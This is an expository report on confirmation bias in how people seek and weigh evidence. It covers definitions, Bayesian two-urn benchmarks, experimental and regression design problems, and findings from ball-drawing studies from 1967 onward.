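# Confirmation bias in seeking and weighing evidence: how it is tested, what experiments found, and what is disputed

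## What confirmation bias is and what it is measured against

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits what one already believes, or to give such evidence more weight than it deserves. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, complaining that superstitious people notice the omens that come true and ignore the more numerous ones that fail. Psychologists have studied it in the laboratory since 1960. Economists have studied it too, because many decisions about money depend on beliefs about uncertain events.

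Confirmation bias can mislead a man who suspects that he is ill. Most people ignore the twinges their bodies steadily produce, but *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) describes how someone who suspects an illness begins to attend to these signals and to notice the ones that fit it. He may choose evidence badly, checking himself for symptoms but never for signs of good health. He may also weigh it badly, taking an ordinary headache as strong evidence of a tumour and a clear scan as weak evidence against one. A month later, he may remember every headache and none of the days without one. This report covers how people choose and weigh evidence and leaves out memory, which has its own research methods and literature.

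### One name for several things

Nickerson uses the term broadly, for any inappropriate bolstering of a belief whose truth is in question. His one firm restriction is that the bias must be "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", which excludes a defence lawyer who deliberately presents only the evidence that helps her client. He concedes that the line between deliberate and unwitting selectivity is hard to draw in practice. He also separates a motivated form, in which people defend a belief they care about, from an unmotivated one, in which they favour a hypothesis in which they have no stake.

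Later definitions are at least as broad. FORRT's glossary entry *Confirmation bias*, written for students of research methods, includes seeking, interpreting, favouring and recalling information that supports a person's beliefs or values. *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research* (Oeberst and Imhoff, 2023) groups several named effects as belief-consistent processing. "Selective exposure" is a preference for information that agrees with one's view, "biased assimilation" is reading new information as support for that view, "disconfirmation bias" is discrediting information that contradicts it, and "belief perseverance" is keeping a belief despite contrary evidence. Oeberst and Imhoff agree with Nickerson that none of these effects requires a motive.

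The term "confirmation bias" originally had a much narrower meaning. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, trace it to a 1960 study by the psychologist Peter Wason, where it described a search strategy in which people who had guessed at a rule tested the guess mainly on cases that fitted it. People can use this strategy without wanting to be proved right, and the result of such a test can still contradict the guess. Hahn and Harris object to the later broadening of the term because the standards for weighing evidence differ from those for seeking or remembering it. Probability theory specifies how far a given piece of evidence should change a person's belief. It is much harder to establish which evidence the person should have looked for or remembered, and an occasional bad outcome does not prove that the search was faulty.

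Two narrower definitions address this difficulty. McKenzie, in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation*, defines the bias as testing or evaluating a hypothesis in a way that systematically leads people to be too confident in it. On this definition, a lopsided search is harmless if the searcher allows for it afterwards. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, leaves out search and reviews only how people update on signals they have already observed. To reflect this narrow focus, he coined the term "prior-biased inference" for drawing stronger conclusions from signals that agree with one's current belief. He also notes that some writers use "confirmation bias" for a different error, giving the prior belief itself too much weight.

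Researchers can also disagree about what counts as confirmation bias in weighing evidence. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, a theoretical paper from 2026, separates "confirmatory updating" from the "confirmatory reading of mixed evidence", in which a person becomes more convinced of a claim after seeing two conflicting signals. The two are not equivalent in its model, where people do not fully trust the signals they receive. Readers therefore learn rather little from a report that "participants showed confirmation bias" unless it also describes the behaviour the researchers counted.

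### Bayes' rule with two urns

Judging whether a person gave evidence too much weight requires knowing how much weight it deserved. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom use Bayes' rule as the standard in *Hypothesis Evaluation From a Bayesian Perspective*. The rule prescribes how a probability should change when evidence arrives, and researchers can also describe people's actual judgments by how they depart from it.

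The standard example, which Benjamin takes from the psychologist Ward Edwards, uses two urns of coloured balls. The red urn has 70% red balls and 30% blue, and the blue urn has the reverse. Someone tosses a coin to pick an urn, keeps the choice secret, and draws balls from it one at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. The question is how probable it is that the balls come from the red urn.

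Before any draw the probability is 50%. This is the prior, and as odds it is 1 to 1. Each ball is a signal. A red ball has a 70% chance of appearing if the urn is the red one and a 30% chance if it is the blue one, and the first number divided by the second, 7/3 or about 2.33, is the signal's likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

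After one red ball, the odds are 7 to 3, a probability of 70%. This is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next draw. A second red ball multiplies the odds by 7/3 again, to 49 to 9, or 84.5%. If the second ball is blue instead, its likelihood ratio of 3/7 cancels the first ball's 7/3, and the probability returns to 50%.

The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false, and people easily forget the second part. Nickerson's example is a mind reader who describes a client's character in terms that fit almost anybody. The client notices that a real mind reader would give this description but doesn't ask how likely a fraud would be to give it. A fraud would be about as likely to do so, so the ratio is close to 1 and the description should not change the client's opinion.

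Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On the scale of log odds, every red ball adds 0.847 (the natural logarithm of 7/3) and every blue ball subtracts 0.847, whatever the person's current odds. So only the surplus of one colour over the other matters. Two red balls out of two are exactly as strong evidence as 51 red balls out of 100, because the surplus is two in both cases, and both give 84.5%. Benjamin remarks that most people find this hard to believe.

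Using log odds also helps avoid mistaking equal moves in percentage points for even-handedness. Suppose a person has seen one red ball and stands at 70%. For her, a second red ball is a confirming signal and a blue ball is an equally strong disconfirming one. Bayes' rule moves her up by 14.5 percentage points on the red ball and down by 20 on the blue. If she moved 17 points either way, she would look even-handed, but in log odds she would have moved about a quarter more than Bayes' rule gives on the red ball and about a seventh less on the blue. This is biased weighting, which means moving further, relative to Bayes' rule, on a confirming signal than on an equally strong disconfirming one.

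### What looks like the bias and is something else

A person can hold a strong prior and still weigh new evidence correctly. Someone who has good grounds for being 99% sure of the red urn should drop only to 97.7% on seeing a blue ball, and that small change gives the ball its full weight. In McKenzie's everyday example, somebody across the room fails to return a smile. An observer who knows him as a good friend may conclude that he probably didn't see it, while one who knows him as distant may think a snub more likely. Both may be reasoning correctly, because they know different things about him.

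A small change in belief can also be correct because the evidence is weak. If the urns held 51% and 49% red balls, drawing one red ball would justify raising one's confidence that it came from the first urn from 50% to only 51%. An observer who overestimates the strength of the evidence will think a person who judged it correctly is being stubborn.

Conservatism and base-rate neglect are also errors, but they are distinct from confirmation bias. Conservatism means updating too little on signals of every kind, welcome or not. If eight red balls and four blue ones are drawn from the urn, the surplus of four red balls makes the probability of the red urn 97%, but Edwards thought that most people would intuitively put it at 70% or 80%. Benjamin calls this pattern "underinference" and keeps "conservatism" for one theory of its cause. Base-rate neglect means giving the prior too little weight when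 combining it with a signal. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Green. The likelihood ratio is 4 and the prior odds are 15 to 85, so the probability that the cab was Green is 41%. Someone who answers 80% has used the witness's accuracy and ignored the prior.

Benjamin puts both errors into a single formula, which goes back to the economist David Grether:

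posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

When c and d both equal 1, this is Bayes' rule. Conservatism means c is below 1, and base-rate neglect means d is below 1. Biased weighting means c is larger for confirming signals than for disconfirming ones. These errors are easy to confuse in a single answer, as the invented numbers in the table show. The person in the table gives the red urn a 70% probability and then sees one more ball. In each row after the first, the error lowers the exponent it affects to one half, but biased weighting does so only when the ball is blue.

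| How the person responds | After a red ball | After a blue ball |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 84.5% | 50% |
| Conservatism | 78.1% | 60.4% |
| Base-rate neglect | 78.1% | 39.6% |
| Biased weighting | 84.5% | 60.4% |

After the blue ball, the conservative person and the biased one give the same answer. Both seem to favour the red urn too strongly, so an observer who sees only responses to unwelcome evidence cannot tell them apart. Their responses to the red ball differ. Base-rate neglect can hide a bias towards a prior belief because it pulls people away from that belief. A person who neglected the prior and also gave the blue ball half its weight would answer 50%, which is the correct figure. Benjamin stresses that one person can make both errors, which push in opposite directions, so researchers estimate them together in a regression.

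### Who picks the evidence

The man who thinks he is ill may grow more certain over a month either because he looked only where symptoms were likely to turn up, or because he looked everywhere and misjudged what he found. The urn experiments rule out the first explanation. Chance draws the balls, so people cannot steer towards agreeable ones. Everyone knows what each urn contains, and therefore the likelihood ratio, and if the earlier draws stay on view, people barely need to rely on memory. If they still respond unequally to red and blue, their choice of evidence cannot be the reason. This is the case for starting with supplied evidence, meaning evidence that the experimenter or chance selects. However, psychologists generally expect the bias to be stronger when evidence is ambiguous. Balls from an urn are about as unambiguous as evidence gets, and Benjamin accepts that they may understate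 the bias.

Someone who weighs evidence correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion if the evidence was selected before it reached them. Suppose a friend draws ten balls from the blue urn, gets three red and seven blue, and mentions only the red ones. A listener who takes the three red balls for the whole sample and applies Bayes' rule correctly arrives at 92.7% for the red urn. All ten balls would have given her 3.3%. She is wrong about how the balls reached her, and therefore about their likelihood ratio. If she knew that her friend had drawn ten and left out the blue ones, she could work out the missing seven and correct herself. *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases* (2000) argues that samples from the world and from memory tend to be skewed, and that people lack the ability to understand and control for this.

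People who weigh answers correctly cannot expect to become more confident in a hypothesis simply by choosing a convenient question. McKenzie imagines a planet with equal numbers of Gloms and Fizos, where 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos wear hula hoops. Someone who suspects that a creature is a Glom asks whether it wears one. The answer will be "no" 70% of the time, and "no" favours the Glom hypothesis. But a "no" should raise the probability that the creature is a Glom only from 50% to 64%, while the rarer "yes" should cut it to 17%, so the average over the two answers is still exactly 50%. Choosing the question does harm when a person treats the common, weak answer and the rare, strong one as about equally informative.

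*Rational Learning and Information Sampling* (2011) proves that people can still make systematic errors when they know how their sample arose and process it perfectly, provided they have an interest in the outcome of their search. For example, a diner who has a poor first meal at a restaurant goes elsewhere and never learns that the cook was having a bad night. If her first meal is unusually good, she comes back, and later meals correct her impression. As a result, opinions that are too low tend to last longer than opinions that are too high. The diner has not necessarily made a mistake, since she wanted to eat well rather than rank restaurants accurately.

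Selective exposure means only a preference for sources that agree with one's views, which is not enough to make a choice of evidence biased. To show bias, a researcher has to show that people picked a source because it was likely to agree with them and that they gave up accuracy by doing so.

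## Designing and analysing a test with supplied evidence

The standard test with supplied evidence is a paid version of the two-urn problem. Charness and Dave used a typical design in *Confirmation bias with motivated beliefs* (2017), and Mapping Ignorance's *An experiment on confirmation bias* (2017) describes it in detail. The urns had the same 7:3 and 3:7 mixtures as before, but with black and white balls. The experimenters drew six balls from one urn, putting each ball back before the next draw. After every draw, participants estimated how likely it was that the balls came from each urn, and better estimates earned more money. They did this six-draw task ten times.

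### What each step rules out

Researchers who choose at random between urns with known contents know both the likelihood ratio and the prior, which is rare outside the laboratory. Someone who reads a drug trial may distrust its sponsor, and a researcher who is unaware of this cannot work out how much the trial should have changed that person's belief. Benjamin calls such private considerations "ancillary matters" and notes that urn experiments leave little room for them.

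A test can use priors other than 50%. In Barron's *Belief updating*, an experiment with 222 people in London and Berlin, the roll of a virtual die determined whether a mainly blue or a mainly red urn was used. Participants knew the chance of the blue urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and each of them faced all five priors. Strong priors were therefore not confined to a particular sort of person. When people judge something about themselves, however, their priors may depend on what sort of person they are. If they judge whether they scored in the top half of an intelligence test, high scorers receive more favourable signals and may also handle probabilities better. An apparent difference in how people respond to favourable and unfavourable signals may then be a difference between high and low scorers.

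The signals should be equally strong in both directions, because people do not give weak and strong signals the same share of their proper weight. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed 118 students a grid of black and white squares, whose proportions set the prior, and then the result of a computer test that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When students saw the grid for a quarter of a second, they gave the weaker test 63% of the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes and the stronger test only 33%. If one urn holds 90% red balls and the other 50%, with the rest blue, a red ball has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favour of the first urn, while a blue ball has a ratio of 5 against it. Someone who leans towards the first urn will therefore get weak confirming signals and strong disconfirming ones, and if she underweights all strong signals,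 she will seem to resist unwelcome evidence. Urns with mirrored proportions, such as 7:3 and 3:7, avoid this problem.

Putting each ball back keeps the likelihood ratio the same throughout. Random draws can still produce runs of one colour, and some people read too much into a run, an error known as the hot-hand fallacy. When the prior is 50%, the second ball can confirm a participant's belief only by repeating the colour of the first. The same is true of the third ball if the first two matched. The fourth ball is the first that can confirm the belief without repeating the previous colour, as when red follows red, red, blue. Researchers who rely on the first few draws may therefore mistake a response to runs for a response to confirmation. Barron's unequal priors also help with this problem, because with a prior of five in six even the first ball confirms or disconfirms the participant's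 belief.

Researchers need to ask for a probability after every draw to know what each participant believed before the next ball, and so whether that ball confirmed or contradicted the belief. But a person who has just written down 70% may be reluctant to revise it. A researcher can check for this by showing a second group the same balls and asking for a probability only at the end.

Payment gives people a reason to think and to answer honestly, but the form of payment can distort what they report. Barron used the quadratic scoring rule. In units of the largest prize, it pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not, where r is the stated probability. For someone whose true belief is p, the expected payment changes with r at the rate 2(p − r), so it peaks at r = p. A person who cares only about the average payment therefore does best by reporting her true belief, but one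 who dislikes risk will shade her answers towards 50%, where the two payments are equal. If she shrinks all her log odds by a fifth, every change in log odds she reports will be a fifth too small, and she will look conservative although she reasons perfectly.

Barron measured the shading directly with a separate task in which participants stated twenty known probabilities, such as the 75% chance that the computer would pick a number between 1 and 75. Barron used these answers to fit a curve for each person linking true to stated probabilities, then inverted the curve to estimate the beliefs behind their urn answers. The correction noticeably changed the estimated beliefs in the group with the clearest incentive to shade. It hardly changed the estimated weights, perhaps because people had shaded by similar amounts before and after each signal.

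Chan and colleagues offered participants three dollars for an answer within three percentage points of the correct one. They preferred this rule because participants could understand it immediately, and earlier research had found that complicated rules can bias answers even when honesty is the best strategy in theory. However, the simple rule rewards the answer most likely to fall within that range, which may not be the person's average belief.

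A participant should also have no stake in which urn is being used, unless the study is about the effect of that stake. In Charness and Dave's experiment, players in one role earned 25 tokens in a game attached to the mainly black urn and 30 in the game attached to the mainly white one. A white ball could therefore be good news for them as well as support for what they already believed. Players in the other role earned 20 tokens either way, so their answers give a cleaner test of confirmation bias.

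### The equation and its regression

To analyse such answers, Benjamin extends the formula with exponents c and d so that the weight on a signal can depend on whether it confirms the person's current belief. This is his equation (8.1), in slightly simpler notation:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^(c0 + C × c_conf + D × c_disconf) × (prior odds)^d

C equals 1 for a confirming signal and 0 otherwise, and D equals 1 for a disconfirming signal and 0 otherwise. A signal is confirming if the likelihood ratio and the prior odds are both above 1 or both below 1. The baseline weight, c0, applies when the person thinks the two urns are equally likely. Confirmation adds c_conf to that weight, and disconfirmation adds c_disconf, which is normally negative. As before, d is the weight on the prior. Biased weighting means that c_conf is zero or more, c_disconf is zero or less, and at least one of them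 is not zero.

The baseline, c0, is estimated from signals that arrive when priors are equal and neither urn is favoured. The first ball in Charness and Dave's design is always such a signal. Without such signals, every signal would be either confirming or disconfirming, and the data would yield only two totals, c0 + c_conf and c0 + c_disconf. Suppose these are 0.8 and 0.4. The gap shows biased weighting, but people could have given extra weight to confirming balls, too little to disconfirming ones, or both. If the first draws give a baseline of 0.8, the whole gap comes from giving too little weight to disconfirming balls.

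Taking logarithms turns the equation into a regression that any statistics program can estimate. If L is the log of the likelihood ratio (0.847 for a ball favouring the first urn, −0.847 for one favouring the second) and P is the log of the prior odds, then:

log posterior odds = β0 + β1 L + β2 P + β3 (C × L) + β4 (D × L) + error

Here β1 estimates c0, β2 estimates d, and β3 and β4 estimate c_conf and c_disconf. The constant β0 measures any general lean towards one urn and is zero for a Bayesian. From the second draw onwards, P comes from the participant's own previous answer.

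Anyone who uses the regression from Benjamin's working paper should check its last two terms. His equation (8.2) includes C and D on their own, but taking the logarithm of (8.1) gives C and D each multiplied by L. His remark that β1 + β3 above 1 means overreaction to confirming signals is also correct only if they are multiplied. Without L, C would push the answer towards the same urn after every confirming signal, even for people who favour the other urn. Charness and Dave coded the signal as +1 or −1, so the Bayesian weight on their scale is 0.847, and their coefficients need converting before anyone compares them with 1.

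### Why one answer fits several biases

This example again starts with a person who gives the red urn a 70% probability. Because raw percentage points mislead, the table compares three invented people who make errors with a Bayesian. Its last column starts from 84.5%, the correct belief after two red balls.

| Who answers | Weight on confirming / disconfirming signals | Weight on prior | From 70%: red / blue | From 84.5%: red / blue |
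|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 / 1 | 1 | 84.5% / 50% | 92.7% / 70% |
| Biased weighting | 0.8 / 0.4 | 1 | 82.1% / 62.4% | 91.5% / 79.5% |
| Base-rate neglect | 1 / 1 | 0.8 | 82.1% / 45.8% | 90.1% / 62.4% |
| Conservatism with an overweighted prior | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.2 | 82.1% / 62.4% | 92.7% / 82.1% |

The three people who make errors all answer 82.1% when a red ball follows a belief of 70%. *Belief Bias Identification* (Gonzalez-Fernandez, 2026) gives the general reason: one probability report provides one equation, which is not enough to determine two unknown weights. Asking about a blue ball as well identifies the person with base-rate neglect, who answers 45.8%. It still does not distinguish biased weighting from conservatism with an overweighted prior, because both produce an answer of 62.4%.

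If x is the prior log odds, d the weight on the prior, L the strength of one ball, and a and b the total weights on confirming and disconfirming signals, then the two possible answers are dx + aL and dx − bL. Their midpoint is dx + (a − b)L/2, so a midpoint too far towards the favoured urn can come from d above 1 or from a above b. Only the part due to d grows as the prior gets stronger, so the researcher needs priors of at least two strengths besides 50% to separate the two causes. After a blue ball, the person with biased weighting moves from 84.5% to 79.5%, and the one who overweights the prior moves from 84.5% to 82.1%.

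Even varied priors may not be enough to separate confirmation bias from a change in d. Equation (8.1) assumes that the extra weight on confirming signals is the same whether a person is 55% or 95% sure. Benjamin points out in a footnote that the bias might instead grow steadily with the strength of the prior, in which case it could equally well be described as a change in d. If the weights are c0 + kx for a confirming ball and c0 − kx for a disconfirming one, the answers become (d + kL)x + c0L and (d + kL)x − c0L. With one pair of urns, L never changes, so no amount of data can separate k from d. An experiment that also varied the mixture of balls could separate them.

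These ambiguities matter when comparing studies. Barron's regression has one weight for signals favouring the blue urn, another for signals favouring the red urn, and a third for the prior. Barron calls a prior weight above 1 "confirmatory bias". Under Benjamin's definition that is a different error, and the regression has no term for the bias Benjamin defines.

People may also follow a rule of thumb unrelated to exponents. Chan and colleagues found that the average move was about the same number of percentage points whatever the prior, and Benjamin lists three other experiments with the same regularity. Someone who always moves ten points in the direction of the signal would, at a prior of 70%, give a weight of 0.64 to a confirming ball and 0.52 to a disconfirming one. At a prior of 85%, the weights would be 1.43 and 0.75. She treats the two kinds of ball unequally by the Bayesian standard,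 but only because she ignores her prior. Benjamin says he does not know how to interpret the regularity, and either a preference for agreeable evidence or a fixed step could produce a positive c_conf.

### Noise in the stated beliefs

People make random errors when they state probabilities. Each error enters the regression twice, because each answer is the outcome for one draw and the prior for the next. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in stated log odds, a simple regression will underestimate d by about a fifth, and a group of perfect Bayesians will appear to have the base-rate neglect shown in the table.

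Noise in stated beliefs can also make unbiased people appear to have confirmation bias. Suppose two people have seen one red ball and both believe, correctly, that the probability of the red urn is 70%, but one carelessly writes 65% and the other 75%. Both then answer the next question perfectly, giving 84.5% after a red ball and 50% after a blue one. Because their later answers are the same despite their different stated priors, the regression estimates that the prior has no effect (d = 0). The last ball must then account for their entire answer, which requires a weight of 2 for a confirming ball and 0 for a disconfirming one. These estimates imply total base-rate neglect and extreme biased weighting, although neither person is biased. Real data contain beliefs of several strengths, which makes the distortion smaller but need not remove it. Charness and Dave's estimates show both base-rate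 neglect and extra weight on confirming signals, so it matters whether an analysis that finds this combination has dealt with noise.

The usual remedy is an instrument, a quantity that tracks people's true beliefs but is unrelated to errors in how they report them. Barron calculated the Bayesian posterior from the assigned prior and the balls drawn so far, used it to predict each stated belief, and put the prediction into the regression in place of the stated belief. The ordinary regression had shown slight base-rate neglect in all three groups, but this disappeared when the instrument was used. Chan and colleagues used the true proportion of squares in the grid as an instrument for the prior that students reported. The weight on the prior stayed below 1, at 0.76 after a brief look at the grid and 0.88 after a long one, so noise in the reported priors does not account for all base-rate neglect.

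The instrument also deals with a second problem. Someone who overreacts to every ball reaches an extreme belief early and then overreacts again, usually in the same direction because the balls come from the same urn. A regression that pools her with people who react less will attribute some of her later overreaction to her prior and overestimate d. Using the Bayesian posterior as the instrument avoids this because it does not depend on how strongly she reacts.

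Using the instrument barely changed Barron's estimated weights on the signals, as one would expect when the balls are drawn at random. The same cannot be assumed for equation (8.1), because whether a ball is labelled confirming or disconfirming depends on the participant's stated belief, including any mistakes in stating it. A careful analysis would therefore also assign the labels from the Bayesian posterior and instrument the terms that contain them. The drawback is that a participant who sincerely but wrongly favours the blue urn will then have her signals labelled the wrong way round. Running the analysis both ways shows how much the results depend on the choice of labels.

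One of Barron's checks needs no regression. It compares people who start with a one-in-six chance of the blue urn and see a blue ball with people who start with a five-in-six chance and see a red ball. These situations are mirror images, so anyone who treats the two urns alike should give mirror-image answers, Bayesian or not. The comparison shows whether it is safe to combine people who favour different urns, as equation (8.1) does. It cannot reveal biased weighting, because both balls are disconfirming.

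### Answers near 50%, at the ends of the scale and in round numbers

The labels are least reliable when the reported belief is close to 50%. After one black and one white ball the correct answer is exactly 50%, and if a participant believes this but types 52%, her next ball will be labelled confirming or disconfirming when it is neither. Another participant may believe 55% and type 45%, which swaps the labels. If a fifth of all labels are swapped at random, true weights of 0.8 and 0.4 will be estimated as 0.72 and 0.48, and the gap will shrink from 0.40 to 0.24. Typing slips can therefore shrink the estimated bias through the labels while inflating it through the prior, and the net effect is hard to predict. To reduce mislabelling, the researcher can treat a band such as 45% to 55% as equal priors. The researcher should fix the band before seeing the data and report the result with and without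 it.

Answers of 0% and 100% have no log odds. Chan and colleagues dropped them from their regression, which cut 2,360 observations to 2,093. Dropping them skews a test for confirmation bias because people reach the ends of the scale mostly after confirming signals, so the analysis loses some of the strongest reactions to agreeable evidence. Replacing 100% with a number just below it keeps those answers but makes the result depend on an arbitrary choice. If somebody goes from 84.5% to 100% on one red ball, the implied weight is 3.4 if the researcher substitutes 99% and 6.2 if she substitutes 99.9%. There is also a ceiling effect, because someone who has already answered 100% cannot go higher and her next confirming ball will seem to have no weight. Using weak signals and few draws keeps honest answers away from the ends. For example, five balls from Barron's 5:3 urns can take a Bayesian who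 starts at five in six no higher than 98.5%.

Rounding causes a similar but smaller problem. After two, three and four red balls from the 7:3 urn, a perfect Bayesian's exact answers would be 84.5%, 92.7% and 96.7%. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, she reports 85%, 95% and 95%, which imply a weight of 1.43 on the third ball and zero on the fourth. Before interpreting small differences between weights, a researcher can simulate Bayesians who round like the participants and run the same regression on their answers.

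### Whom to leave out

Many participants sometimes move in the wrong direction, for instance by becoming more confident in the red urn after a blue ball. Chan and colleagues counted about 27% of updates as wrong-way moves. Comprehension tests did not screen these participants out, since 101 of the 118 students made no mistake on four checks built into the experiment. Barron removed the 18% of participants who moved the wrong way more than five times in 25, and then 210 of the remaining 910 rounds. In both experiments the main results were similar with and without the wrong-way moves.

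Removing wrong-way moves is meant to exclude answers that probably come from people who misunderstood the task or were not paying attention, but in a test for confirmation bias it may also remove the bias itself. In a model by the economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag, which Benjamin describes, a person sometimes mistakes a disconfirming signal for a confirming one and otherwise applies Bayes' rule. Suppose she misreads 30% of disconfirming balls. Those balls move her belief the full distance in the wrong direction and the other 70% move it the full distance in the right direction, so the average weight on disconfirming balls is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4, compared with 1 for confirming balls. If the researcher deletes the wrong-way moves, both weights become 1 and the data no longer show a large bias.

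Inattention should affect confirming and disconfirming signals equally. A participant who misreads 15% of balls, whatever their colour, will have an average weight of 0.7 on both kinds. Researchers should therefore compare how often wrong-way moves follow each kind of signal before deleting any of those moves. If they want to exclude careless participants, it is safer to judge carelessness by the first ball of each round, when the prior is 50% and there is no belief to confirm. They should still report the full-sample results alongside those for the reduced sample.

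People who never change their answers are a milder problem. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, 41 of the 118 students did not change their answer in any task after a long look at the grid, so their weights are zero for both kinds of signal. Including them pulls the average gap between the two weights towards zero, but if they are excluded, the analysis only measures how people weigh evidence when they use it.

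### Estimating several biases at once

Most analyses allow for two or three errors. If people also make an error that the equation leaves out, researchers can mistake its effects for those of an error it includes. Gonzalez-Fernandez examined how often this happens by estimating many errors from the same answers. The experiment had 88 participants and 99 urns of 100 balls each, with from 1 to 99 red balls in an urn. In each of 30 tasks, the computer picked an urn at random and showed one to three balls from it. Participants then used two sliders to state the percentage of red balls they expected and how uncertain they were. They saw three, five or seven more balls from the same urn and answered again.

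The two sliders together describe a whole distribution of belief. Gonzalez-Fernandez converts that distribution into two numbers, which can be read as counts of the red and blue balls a person feels she has seen. Each update gives two equations, whereas a single probability would give only one. In half the tasks, participants also earned a cent for every red ball in the urn, which made it possible to estimate the effect of wanting a particular answer.

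Gonzalez-Fernandez then fitted eight versions of the model to each participant. All of them allowed for misweighting of signals and priors, but they differed in whether they also allowed for confirmation, preferences about the outcome, and runs of one colour. When one more group of errors was added to the model, an average of 32.5% of the participants labelled as overreacting to signals in general ("overinference") no longer received that label. When the added group was runs of colour, 75 out of 143 labels disappeared. Only 1.9% of the labels for base-rate neglect and 7.2% of those for the hot-hand fallacy disappeared. Gonzalez-Fernandez notes that a label that disappears was not necessarily wrong. But about 65% of participants showed the hot-hand fallacy in the full model, so the overlap between runs and confirmation in the standard urn design is a practical concern.

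Few participants showed confirmation bias, and none did under a stricter threshold that allowed for the twelve tests run on each person. This is weaker evidence against biased weighting than it seems, because Gonzalez-Fernandez defines the bias differently from equation (8.1). A signal is less confirming the further its share of red balls is from the share the person expected. In the basic model, a biased person responds to a less confirming signal by taking the same amount off both her red and blue counts. Suppose she starts with counts of 9 red and 9 blue, then sees eight red balls and two blue. The correct counts are 17 and 11, for an expected share of 60.7% red. Taking two off each leaves 15 and 9, or 62.5%. The bias has moved her further towards the surprising evidence, whereas in equation (8.1) it would move her less. The fitted model allows different adjustments for red and blue, but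 its coefficients still do not measure the gap between c_conf and c_disconf.

The uncertainty slider is another weakness. For someone who expects 50% red balls, a stated standard deviation of two percentage points implies the confidence warranted by seeing about 620 balls, and one percentage point implies about 2,500. Participants had seen ten at most. A small movement of the slider can therefore greatly change the implied counts, and in the simplest model, fitted to all participants together, the estimated weight on a red ball was 37, whereas Bayes' rule gives 1. Gonzalez-Fernandez added artificial noise to the slider answers and found that the hot-hand fallacy was still the most common error and the classification of overinference was still fragile. This suggests that the ranking would hold with somewhat noisier answers, but it doesn't show what less noisy answers would have produced.

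## What the experiments with coloured balls found

In 1967, Pitz, Downing and Reinhold published the first ball-drawing experiment aimed directly at biased weighting. As Benjamin describes it, thirty people judged which of two equally likely bags a series of balls came from. One colour made up 60%, 70% or 80% of the first bag, the proportions were reversed in the second, and participants knew this. Ten people saw the balls in groups of five, ten saw them in groups of ten, and ten saw them in groups of twenty. People generally adjusted their judgements too little, especially when the samples were large or the bags were easy to tell apart. The shortfall was smaller when the balls favoured the bag they already thought more likely.

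### After a single contrary ball

After one disconfirming ball, many individual participants either kept the same answer or became more confident in the bag that the ball counted against. Geller and Pitz (1968) and Pitz (1969) found the same behaviour in experiments that asked for a new answer after every ball.

The averages are weaker evidence of bias than they look, because much of the result could arise without any preference for agreeable evidence. In this experiment, as in some others, people typically changed their estimates by the same number of percentage points whatever they believed beforehand, and a fixed step can produce unequal weights by itself. With 60:40 bags, a five-point step from 85% gives a confirming ball a weight of 1.14 and a disconfirming one 0.86. With 70:30 bags, both weights are well below 1. Pitz, Downing and Reinhold reported much the same pattern. Their participants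 often changed their estimates too much after confirming balls if the bags were hard to tell apart and they were already fairly sure, and too little otherwise. The difference between their responses to the two kinds of ball also widened as they grew surer.

A fixed step cannot explain why some people left their answers unchanged, but inertia might. Henckel, Menzies and colleagues (2018) modelled belief change as two decisions, first whether to change an answer and then by how much. Their participants went through stretches without changing their answers, many needed considerable evidence before they did, and the changes they made were too small. Inertia should also keep answers unchanged after confirming balls, so unchanged answers suggest confirmation bias only if they are more common after disconfirming balls. Changes in the wrong direction are the hardest of the 1967 results to explain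 without confirmation bias, provided they were not equally common after confirming balls.

Pitz, Downing and Reinhold thought that people might not see an isolated contrary ball as evidence against their view. Someone who is fairly sure she is drawing from a bag with 80% red balls expects a blue one now and then, so it does not surprise her. But the other bag yields blue balls four times as often, so if she was 94% sure, one blue ball should lower that to 80%. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom proposed a similar account, in which people ask how well the evidence fits the hypothesis they favour and forget to ask how well it fits the alternative.

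The same three researchers also suggested that people dislike lowering a number they have committed to. Pitz tested this in 1969 by varying whether participants could see their previous answer. When they could, they weighed confirming balls more heavily than disconfirming ones. The difference almost vanished when Pitz hid the previous answer or asked for a probability only at the end of the sequence. If that result is right, part of the apparent bias in weighing evidence is a reluctance to contradict a recorded answer.

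Beach and Wise obtained a contrary result in the same year. Their participants reached almost the same final probabilities whether they answered after each ball or only at the end. Both results could hold if answering after every ball makes people cling to their last answer and also neglect the evidence behind it, because these errors would partly cancel in the final figure. But that is conjecture, and of these two published experiments, one supports the commitment explanation and the other counts against it.

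DuCharme and Peterson (1968) found the opposite asymmetry. In their two experiments with normally distributed signals, each draw was a number from one of two overlapping bell curves, and people drew stronger conclusions from disconfirming draws than from confirming ones. Unlike balls from a single pair of bags, these numbers could vary in strength as evidence from draw to draw. People may find it hard to dismiss an extreme disconfirming number as a chance exception. The result shows that the asymmetry in the ball experiments does not hold for every kind of supplied evidence.

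### Two player roles in Charness and Dave's experiment

Charness and Dave returned to the question in 2017, paying participants for their answers and using a regression that separates the weights. The task used six draws from 7:3 urns, and participants knew their role beforehand. "Odd" players would earn the same from either urn, while "Even" players would earn five tokens more if the urn was the mainly white one. Both earned these tokens in a simple game against a new anonymous opponent in each of the ten rounds. According to Mapping Ignorance, Odd players made the theoretically correct move about 85% of the time and Even players about 90%, so most participants evidently understood what they stood to gain.

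Charness and Dave estimated that the baseline weight c0 and the prior weight d in equation (8.1) were both below 1. The extra weight was positive for confirming balls (c_conf) and negative for disconfirming balls (c_disconf), which fits Benjamin's definition of biased weighting. The sum c0 + c_conf exceeded 1, so people over-reacted to confirming balls, although they under-reacted to the first ball of a round.

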